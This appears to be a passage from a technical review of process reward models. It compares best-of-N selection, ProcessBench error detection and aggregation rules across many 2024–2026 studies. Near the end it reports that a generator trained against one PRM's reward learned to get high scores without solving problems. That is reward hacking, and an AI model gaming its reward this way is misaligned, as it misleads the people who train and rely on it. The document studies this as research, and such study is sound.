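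Gan and colleagues' PRM predicts whether each step breaks or repairs the solution, and they use final-answer labels to make up for the missing ones. If a solution seems to go wrong but ends correctly, training lowers the predicted probability that the suspect step broke it and raises the predicted probability that a later step repaired it. The final label can affect the predictions for every earlier step because the model computes the last state from all the break and repair probabilities before it.

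The minimum rule works badly on long traces because it penalises corrected errors and lets false alarms accumulate. If a PRM gives a very low score to 1% of good steps, independently of each other, a flawless chain has a 90% chance of avoiding a false alarm over 10 steps but only a 13% chance over 200. Multiplying the step scores has the same weakness. Using only the last score avoids both problems, but the selection then depends on one number, and the trace may be much longer than any text in the PRM's training data.

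### TrajSelector

In October 2025, *TrajSelector* compared its own small scorer with seven existing reward models on long traces. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode generated the traces for 260 problems from six sets of competition mathematics. The table shows how many problems each method solved.

| Method | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Random chain | 104 | 107 |
| Majority voting | 124 | 144 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 119 | 122 |
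| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 115 | 126 |
| EurusPRM | 127 | 136 |
| TrajSelector | 137 | 150 |
| Pass@N | 168 | 183 |

At N = 32, EurusPRM was the only one of the seven existing models to beat majority voting, and at N = 64 none did. Even ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, designed for long reasoning, scored well below majority voting. TrajSelector averaged 58.8% at N = 32, compared with 54.2% for majority voting, with each benchmark weighted equally.

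TrajSelector's scorer uses the generator's hidden states at the end of each step instead of the text. Hidden states are the internal numbers the generator uses to predict its next token. In training, every step of a chain gets the same label, based on whether the final answer is right. Many steps in a wrong chain are sound, so the scorer can also assign a step to a neutral class without penalty.

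The chain score is the mean of the step scores. Averaging makes more sense here than for scores of step correctness, because every step score predicts whether the chain will end in the right answer, and averaging many predictions of the same thing reduces noise.

TrajSelector's lead over voting shrank from 13 problems at N = 32 to 6 at N = 64. At N = 32, it led by 7 problems with Qwen3-4B as the generator and by 3 with Qwen3-14B. The comparison with older PRMs also favours TrajSelector, because it was trained on chains written by Qwen3-8B and they were not. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using hidden states from that of training on Qwen3-8B's chains.

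The limit of 10,000 tokens per chain may have hurt the older PRMs too, because it probably cut off many chains before they reached an answer.

### Reasoning models in 2026

Liang and colleagues tested longer traces in January 2026, sampling 64 chains per problem from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A vote weighted by PRM scores reached 87.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 86.7% for majority voting. The figures were 67.5% and 65.0% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, and 68.7% and 68.1% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The two competition sets have 30 problems each and GPQA Diamond has 198, so each gain is about one question or less.

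The paper's own scorer, a small network that also reads the generator's hidden states, did better in mathematics. The procedure drops the weakest chains whenever memory runs out during generation, then takes a weighted vote among the rest. Compared with majority voting, this raised accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 HMMT problems from 57.9% to 64.2% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from 62.9% to 66.3% for an 8B DeepSeek model, and from 65.9% to 67.1% for the 14B Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

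Liang and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each generator, using 10,000 of that generator's chains on older HMMT math problems. The scorers still added 1.7 to 3.6 points on a test of whether two programs are equivalent. A scorer trained on its generator's chains may therefore work on a new subject, although part of the gain may come from dropping chains during generation.

The reasoning models in these two comparisons have 4 to 14 billion parameters. A June 2026 test by Zhou and colleagues also includes AIME 2025, but its generators have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. These experiments don't establish whether a PRM would improve on majority voting for the strongest models of late 2026. A useful test would need problems where those models' majority vote is still wrong but some of their chains reach the right answer. Outside researchers also can't use a scorer like TrajSelector's on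 most closed models, because the companies don't provide the hidden states.

### Science, law and other exam subjects

The first evidence from outside the usual benchmarks came in 2023, when Lightman and colleagues tested their large PRM on recent American school exams in physics, chemistry and calculus, and on two mathematics competitions, all released after they had collected the generator's training text. With 100 chains per question, the PRM reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The PRM had been trained on chains from the same generator, though, and most of the subjects rely heavily on calculation.

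In 2025, Zeng and colleagues tested subjects further from mathematics, using 2,059 multiple-choice questions from 14 categories of MMLU-Pro. For each question, they took a weighted vote among 16 chains from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One scorer for weighting the votes was a Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K, a mathematics dataset. Another, VersaPRM, was a Llama PRM trained first on PRM800K and then on judge-labelled chains from all 14 categories.

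| Subject | Majority voting | Weighted voting, Qwen mathematics PRM | Weighted voting, VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | 60.7 | 66.1 |
| Physics | 58.5 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 75.7 | 80.0 |
| Law | 35.9 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| History | 49.2 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| All 14 categories | 57.2 | 58.2 | 61.2 |

The mathematics PRM helped in chemistry and physics but added less than half a point in biology, law, history and philosophy. A weighted vote can hide how uninformative such scores are, because it is close to a plain majority vote when every chain gets a similar score. Best-of-N picks the chain with the highest score, and with it the mathematics PRMs failed to beat majority voting outside mathematics. VersaPRM beat majority voting in mathematics, in related subjects and in the remaining subjects.

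VersaPRM's training chains came from the same generator and question collection as the test, so some of its advantage could come from familiarity with the format. To check this, Zeng and colleagues trained two more PRMs on equal amounts of their data, one only on mathematics questions and the other on a random mix of subjects. The PRM trained on mixed subjects did better, and was slightly ahead even on mathematics, so the variety of subjects itself helped.

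The base model also mattered. A version built on a Qwen mathematics model did worse after the same multi-subject training, and Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge.

VersaPRM also kept its advantage when a 70B Llama model generated the chains. With DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, it gave a slight gain over majority voting on law questions, the only subject tested. This gain could be due to chance, since there were only 145 questions and each is worth 0.7 percentage points.

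### Factual questions and retrieved documents

Some systems search a document collection between reasoning steps, so a PRM for them has to check the facts as well as the logic. If a chain gives the wrong birthplace for a film director and the later steps follow logically from it, a PRM that doesn't compare the claim with the documents may rate every step as correct.

In September 2026, Kim and colleagues sampled 128 chains from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 500 questions from three datasets. They used VersaPRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B for best-of-N selection. With both PRMs, accuracy fell as the pool grew, and it was often lower than with majority voting. Kim and colleagues explain that these PRMs often give high scores to plausible chains with invented facts, and a larger pool contains more such chains.

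They also trained their own PRM to check each step against the retrieved documents. The table gives F1, which measures word overlap, for 128 chains.

| Dataset | Majority voting | Weighted voting, VersaPRM | Weighted voting, retrieval PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 49.2 | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| HotpotQA | 54.6 | 53.9 | 59.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 43.9 | 43.4 | 46.5 |

In best-of-N selection, the retrieval PRM beat majority voting by 4.9 points on HotpotQA, which had supplied some of its training questions, but only matched voting on the other two datasets. Its clear advantage was limited to the kind of question it had seen in training.

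A reasoning chain can also recover from an early mistake. On some questions, the final trained generator in Kim and colleagues' study missed the needed passage in its first search but found it later. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its answers exactly matched the reference for 52.8% of these questions, compared with 44.1% for the whole dataset. The researchers therefore kept the labels for steps after an error when they trained the PRM. But their weighted vote uses each chain's lowest step score, so a failed first search can count against a chain that recovered from it.

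When a model answers from memory, a scorer may have little reasoning to check. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) chose among 32 chains from Qwen3-14B with a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states and is not a PRM. It tested the probe on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-open. The probe was slightly more accurate than majority voting on TriviaQA (77.8% vs. 77.1%) but less accurate on NQ-open (45.8% vs. 49.2%). At least one chain was correct for 87.9% of TriviaQA questions and 69.5% of NQ-open questions (pass@32), so both methods often missed a correct answer that was in the pool.

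### Formal logic

Logic is closer to mathematics, because a program can check whether a step follows from earlier ones. Chi and Wang used this to create training data without human labels in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (May 2026). They started from a correct chain, put an error into one step and recomputed the later steps from the false result. For example, if a rule is that exactly one of two claims is true, and the first is true, the faulty step might be to conclude that the second is also true. The program then verified that the altered step was invalid.

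Choosing among eight Qwen-2.5-7B chains per problem, the resulting PRM averaged 61.5% on seven logic benchmarks, compared with 54.0% for majority voting and a pass@8 of 80.0%. It beat majority voting on six of the seven. But a scorer adapted to mathematics reached 61.0% on the same benchmarks, so the logic training added little.

The results with Llama-3.1-8B are unclear. Chi and Wang report averages of 59.1% for the PRM and 57.4% for majority voting, but their seven scores for majority voting average 60.9%, which would put it ahead of the PRM. On a task about the timing of events, they report 56.9% for the PRM and 72.0% for majority voting, with a pass@8 of 60.4%. Majority voting can't exceed pass@8, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong.

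### Checking a PRM on a new pool

Testing a PRM on about 200 problems with reference answers is enough to expose a serious failure with a new generator or subject. The problems don't need step labels, but they should resemble those expected in use. The test should also use the planned generator, step format, aggregation rule and N.

Four numbers matter: pass@1, majority voting, best-of-N and pass@N. If best-of-N is no better than pass@1, the scores are useless for picking a chain. If it is better than pass@1 but below majority voting, the PRM costs computation and loses accuracy compared with a free method. Pass@N shows how much room is left. The share of the possible gain that a method achieves is

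(accuracy − pass@1) / (pass@N − pass@1)

In the TrajSelector experiment at N = 32, selecting chains with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B solved 15 more problems than choosing a chain at random, which is used here as pass@1. That is 23% of the 64 additional problems that selection could have solved. Majority voting solved 31% of them and TrajSelector 52%.

A sample of this size is large enough to detect a 10-point loss but too small to confirm a 1-point gain. Evaluators should also split results by subject and answer format, because one group of questions can reverse the average, as MMLU STEM did for the 7B PRM.

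If choosing by PRM score is less accurate than majority voting, reading about 20 of the problems where only the vote was right will often show why. Cut-off chains and unreadable answers are easily fixed problems with the pool or the grader. If chains score low because of errors they later correct, a different aggregation rule is needed. If the PRM accepts false facts or misses subtle errors, it needs training on chains from the new generator or subject. Until then, majority voting is the safer choice for short answers, unless a weighted vote calibrated on the new pair of models is more accurate on separate problems.

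## What a higher best-of-N score says about step checking

Best-of-N accuracy counts only final answers, so a PRM can score higher by better predicting which answers are right, even if it can't tell where a solution goes wrong. A PRM that checks steps well can also lose accuracy, because it may reject a solution that reaches the right answer despite a wrong step.

### When two errors cancel

Suppose the task is to find the area of a square garden with a perimeter of 20 metres. Each side is 5 metres long, so the area is 25 square metres. The table shows an invented pool of two reasoning chains.

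| Chain | Step 1 | Step 2 | Final answer | Scores from a good step checker | Scores from a PRM that mainly judges answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The side is 20 ÷ 2 = 10 | The area is 10² ÷ 4 = 25 | 25 | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| B | The side is 20 ÷ 4 = 5 | The area is 5 × 4 = 20 | 20 | 0.98, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.15 |

Both steps of chain A are wrong, but the errors cancel, so its final answer of 25 is correct. The good step checker gives chain A a product of 0.005 and chain B a product of 0.098, so best-of-2 returns chain B's wrong answer, 20. The other PRM gives them 0.86 and 0.14, so best-of-2 returns 25.

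If the pool also held a chain with no faulty steps, the step checker would choose it and still get the right answer. Good step checking lowers final-answer accuracy only when every chain in the pool that reaches the right answer contains a faulty step.

### ProcessBench

Measuring step checking directly requires solutions in which people have marked the errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, another set of Olympiad-level problems. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, and experts with doctoral-level mathematical training looked for the first wrong step in each. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five experts agreed, and discarded about 30% of the candidate solutions.

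The model must identify the first wrong step or report that the chain has no errors. In one case, the third step is the first to go wrong because it uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so the correct answer is step 3. A PRM's predicted error is usually the first step it scores below 0.5.

Let a be the share of flawed chains in which the model names the right step, and b the share of clean chains that it declares clean. The ProcessBench score is their harmonic mean:

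F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares, so it is low if either share is low. For example, one PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's labels passed 95.0% of the clean Omni-MATH chains but located the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of the two shares is 49.5%, but F1 is 7.7%.

### Better selection, worse error detection

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs of the same size on different labels and tested each on ProcessBench and in their best-of-8 comparison on seven benchmarks.

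| Training labels | Labelled chains | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd dataset | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, their own dataset | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, same 860,000 chains | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The process reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 1.0 point higher than the one trained on human labels in best-of-8, but 16.4 points lower on ProcessBench.

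The best-of-8 gap is too small to support a strong conclusion. About 0.7 of the 1.0 point comes from Minerva Math, and the lead averages less than 0.4 points over the other six benchmarks. When Gadetsky and colleagues repeated best-of-8 selection with three random seeds, accuracy on Minerva Math had a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points for a single PRM. All four PRMs in the table did worse than majority voting (66.2%). It is safer to conclude that a large gap in error detection made almost no difference to best-of-8 accuracy.

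Monte Carlo labels do not always help selection either, since the PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset came last on both measures. The two middle rows give a cleaner comparison because only the labels differ. There, the judge's labels lowered the best-of-8 score by 0.6 points and raised the ProcessBench score by 6.4.

The contrast is sharper with an ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which reached 68.9% in best-of-8, compared with 67.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. When Zhang and colleagues tested the ORM on ProcessBench by having it score each partial solution separately, its F1 was 38.9, compared with 73.5 for the much smaller PRM.

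Part of the disagreement may come from how the two tests use the scores. Best-of-N only ranks chains for the same problem, while ProcessBench compares each step's score with a fixed threshold. If a PRM's scores were all halved, ranking chains by their lowest step score would still select the same one, but every step would fall below the 0.5 threshold, so the PRM would flag an error in every correct chain.

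Something similar may have happened to the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' Monte Carlo labels. It passed only 41.3% of the clean OlympiadBench chains, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. Correct steps on hard problems can get low Monte Carlo labels, and the PRM may have learned to score such steps low. On the easy problems of GSM8K, its F1 was higher than that of the PRM trained on human labels (74.0 against 68.2).

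### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A different explanation from Zhang and colleagues is that generators often reach right answers through flawed steps, and that choosing those chains raises a PRM's best-of-N score. They checked a random sample of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct chains with right answers by hand and found that flawed steps became more common as the problems got harder.

ProcessBench's expert labels show the same trend for its twelve generators.

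| Source of problems | Right-answer chains checked | Share with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

These are rates for open models of 2024, and stronger models may make fewer such mistakes on the same problems.

Good step checking could lower accuracy when every chain that reaches the right answer contains a flawed step. If each right-answer chain on an Omni-MATH problem has an independent 51.8% chance of being flawed, this happens 52% of the time in a pool with one such chain and 7% of the time in a pool with four. On MATH, the figures are 19% and 0.1%. Chains for the same problem often share a mistake, so the real figures for pools with several right-answer chains are probably higher. Even so, the loss of accuracy should occur mostly on hard problems, where few chains reach the right answer.

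Zhang and colleagues then tested whether PRMs find these errors, using the 521 ProcessBench chains that have a right answer and a flawed step. Averaged over the four sources, their released PRMs located the error in 53.9% (7B) and 58.1% (72B) of chains. Every other open PRM averaged below 50%, and the best existing public one, Skywork-PRM-7B, averaged 27.8%. That average overstates Skywork-PRM-7B's accuracy because it weights the four sources equally, and GSM8K has only seven of the chains, four of which the model got right. Over all 521 chains, it located 16.5% of the errors, and no existing public PRM located more than 22%.

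Zhang and colleagues conclude that PRMs accept flawed chains that reach the right answer, which inflates the PRMs' best-of-N accuracy. The test supports this only indirectly, because a PRM that marks the wrong step as the error fails the test but may still give the chain a low score and reject it.

### Low scores on the final step

Zhang and colleagues also examined which step in each chain scored lowest. That step has the most influence on the chain score under the product or minimum rule. For Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM, it was the final step in more than 40% of chains. If every step were equally likely to score lowest, the share would be 20% for five-step chains and 11% for nine-step chains. The final step usually contains the answer, so they argue that these PRMs have shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome. They attribute the shift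 to optimising PRMs for best-of-N.

A low final score can also be correct, because the last step may contain the only error, as in the flamingo chain that forgets to subtract the white ones. The pattern could also come from what the PRM has learned to score. An ideal PRM that scores the whole solution so far, as in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, never raises its score later in the chain, so no step scores lower than the last. Monte Carlo labels have a related effect. The final step of a chain that ends in a wrong answer always gets a 0, because no continuation can change that answer, while earlier steps may still get a 1.

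ProcessBench helps decide between these readings because most of its errors occur in the early steps, where a PRM that detected them would lower its score. The four PRMs have F1 scores of only 31 to 42, which favours Zhang and colleagues' description of how these PRMs behave but doesn't show that optimising for best-of-N caused the behaviour. EurusPRM, for instance, was trained on labels for whole solutions from the start.

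*The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes a process reward model that turned into an outcome reward model during training. After each step, the model predicted the probability that the solution so far contained an error. Training compared only the highest of these probabilities with whether the final answer was wrong. The model soon made meaningful predictions only at the end of the chain, where the outcome is easiest to predict, and gave the same uninformative value everywhere else. Training did not require useful predictions at earlier steps.

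The remedy was to replace the highest probability with a weighted sum:

prediction = Σₜ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Suppose a three-step chain goes wrong at step 2, and α is 1. If the model detects the error only at the end (0, 0, 1), the prediction is 0.58 and the loss is 0.55. If it detects the error from step 2 onward (0, 1, 1), the prediction rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. But a model that flagged every step of every chain would have a high loss on chains that reach the right answer.

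### The case for best-of-N

Best-of-N accuracy measures how often the selected final answer is right, which is what many users care about. The only labels it needs are reference answers, and it reflects the combined effect of the generator, the PRM and the aggregation rule.

Step labels are also less certain than reference answers. For flawed chains on Omni-MATH problems, the first three experts agreed on where the error was only 48% of the time. ProcessBench results also depend on how researchers compute the step scores. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tested ImplicitPRM and similar models and found that using only the current step's tokens gave consistently higher F1 than using all the tokens up to that point.

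Zhou and colleagues argue that step correctness is only an indirect proxy for usefulness, because a valid step can lead into an approach that is hard to finish and an incomplete step can contain the key idea. Their scorer, which was trained to estimate how much a partial solution helps other models, was best or nearly best in most of their best-of-N tests. However, the standard PRM in that comparison was trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels, which already measure success in reaching the correct answer from a given step. The experiment therefore doesn't compare usefulness with correctness as a person would judge it. They also report no test of error detection.

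Gadetsky and colleagues also argue that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly. Their unsupervised PRM has an average F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench, far below the best PRMs. But its best-of-8 accuracy was 60.1%, within the range of 60.0% to 60.8% scored by nine other PRMs.

Those results could also be evidence that best-of-N is a poor test of PRMs. Six of the ten PRMs appear in Zhang and colleagues' ProcessBench results, where their F1 ranges from 26.6 to 73.5. Their best-of-8 scores were close, even though pass@8 was 69.1%, so a better selector could have scored much higher. The scoring rule may have contributed, because Gadetsky and colleagues scored chains by their last step, which lowers the accuracy of some of these PRMs.

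### PRMs of 2026 on both measures

In September 2026, Gan and colleagues tested seven PRMs in both ways. The best-of-N figures are their MATH500 results averaged over all six generators. A single chain from these generators was right 64.4% of the time.

| PRM | Training labels | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues' PRM | Human step labels and final answers | 74.4 | 65.8 |
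| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, filtered by a judge | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| OVM | Final answers only | 73.9 | 37.6 |
| Joint-Supervised PRM | Human step labels and final answers | 73.6 | 61.5 |
| CRM, extended version | Human step labels and final answers | 73.4 | 46.3 |
| Supervised PRM | Human step labels only | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Pseudo-Label PRM | Human step labels and the model's own guesses | 66.1 | 2.1 |

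The same reversal appears here, with a larger best-of-N gap. OVM beat the Supervised PRM by 4.8 points in best-of-N but trailed it by 19.0 on ProcessBench. OVM led in best-of-N with all six generators, but more than half of its average lead came from one, the Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The set-up also favoured OVM, because the last step's score decided each selection and the human-labelled data include the final steps of few flawed chains.

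The best-of-N and ProcessBench rankings still agree on the top two PRMs and on the worst one. The rank correlation across all seven is 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across the six PRMs in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, it is only 0.14. That paper's new PRM ranks first on both measures, but the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels ranks third in best-of-N and last on ProcessBench. With so few PRMs, both correlations are very uncertain.

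Gan and colleagues also retrained their own PRM without step labels. Its best-of-N accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but its F1 fell by 9.6, to 56.2. Judged by best-of-N alone, the step labels would seem almost worthless. The lower F1 was still about as high as the Supervised PRM's, so a PRM trained on final answers can learn to judge steps as well as outcomes, provided that the training method connects the outcome to earlier steps.

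Agreement was stronger in a test on agents that use tools such as search engines. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 agent runs with 8,509 human step labels and had 20 language models judge them. Models that were better at judging whether a run succeeded were also better at judging its steps, and adding step judgments to outcome judgments improved best-of-N selection. These models differ widely in general ability, and greater ability probably helps with both tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs of similar ability that had learned from different labels, and found that those better at one task were not always better at the other.

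### Overseeing reasoning as well as answers

The errors in chain A cancel out, so they don't matter to a user who needs only the garden's area. But someone who relies on its first step to buy fencing for one side will buy twice as much as needed. For proofs, teaching or safety checks, the steps have to be right, and best-of-N accuracy is weak evidence that a PRM can check them.

The problem is more serious for agents, because a wrong step can have consequences before the run ends. For example, an agent can't take back an email it has sent. Fan and colleagues found that between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the source of the tasks, and scoring based only on success would miss all of these errors.

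A PRM's best-of-N score is also weak evidence of how well the PRM will work as a training reward. Gadetsky and colleagues compared their unsupervised PRM with one they trained on human labels, and the best-of-8 accuracies were almost the same, at 60.1% and 60.0%. When they used each PRM as the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run with the supervised PRM collapsed within 50 iterations because the generator learned to get high scores without solving the problems. The run with the unsupervised PRM finished without signs of this, although both PRMs eventually failed with another generator.

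A developer who claims that a PRM checks reasoning should report several results together:

- Best-of-N accuracy, with pass@1, majority voting, pass@N, the aggregation rule and the variation between repeated pools.
- Accuracy on flawed and on clean chains separately, as well as F1, with the threshold and the formula for the step scores.
- The share of errors found in chains with right answers, counted over all cases so that a tiny subset can't dominate.
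- How often the lowest score falls on the final step, and whether scores drop at the first error that people marked.
- The share of selected right-answer chains that are sound throughout, from a hand check of a random sample.

Checking the selected chains by hand is the most direct way to see whether a PRM that selects right answers also selects sound reasoning. Suppose two PRMs each select right answers on 400 of 500 problems, and experts check 100 of those chains for each PRM. If 90 are sound for one PRM and 70 for the other, the two differ by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.5, even though their best-of-N accuracy is identical.
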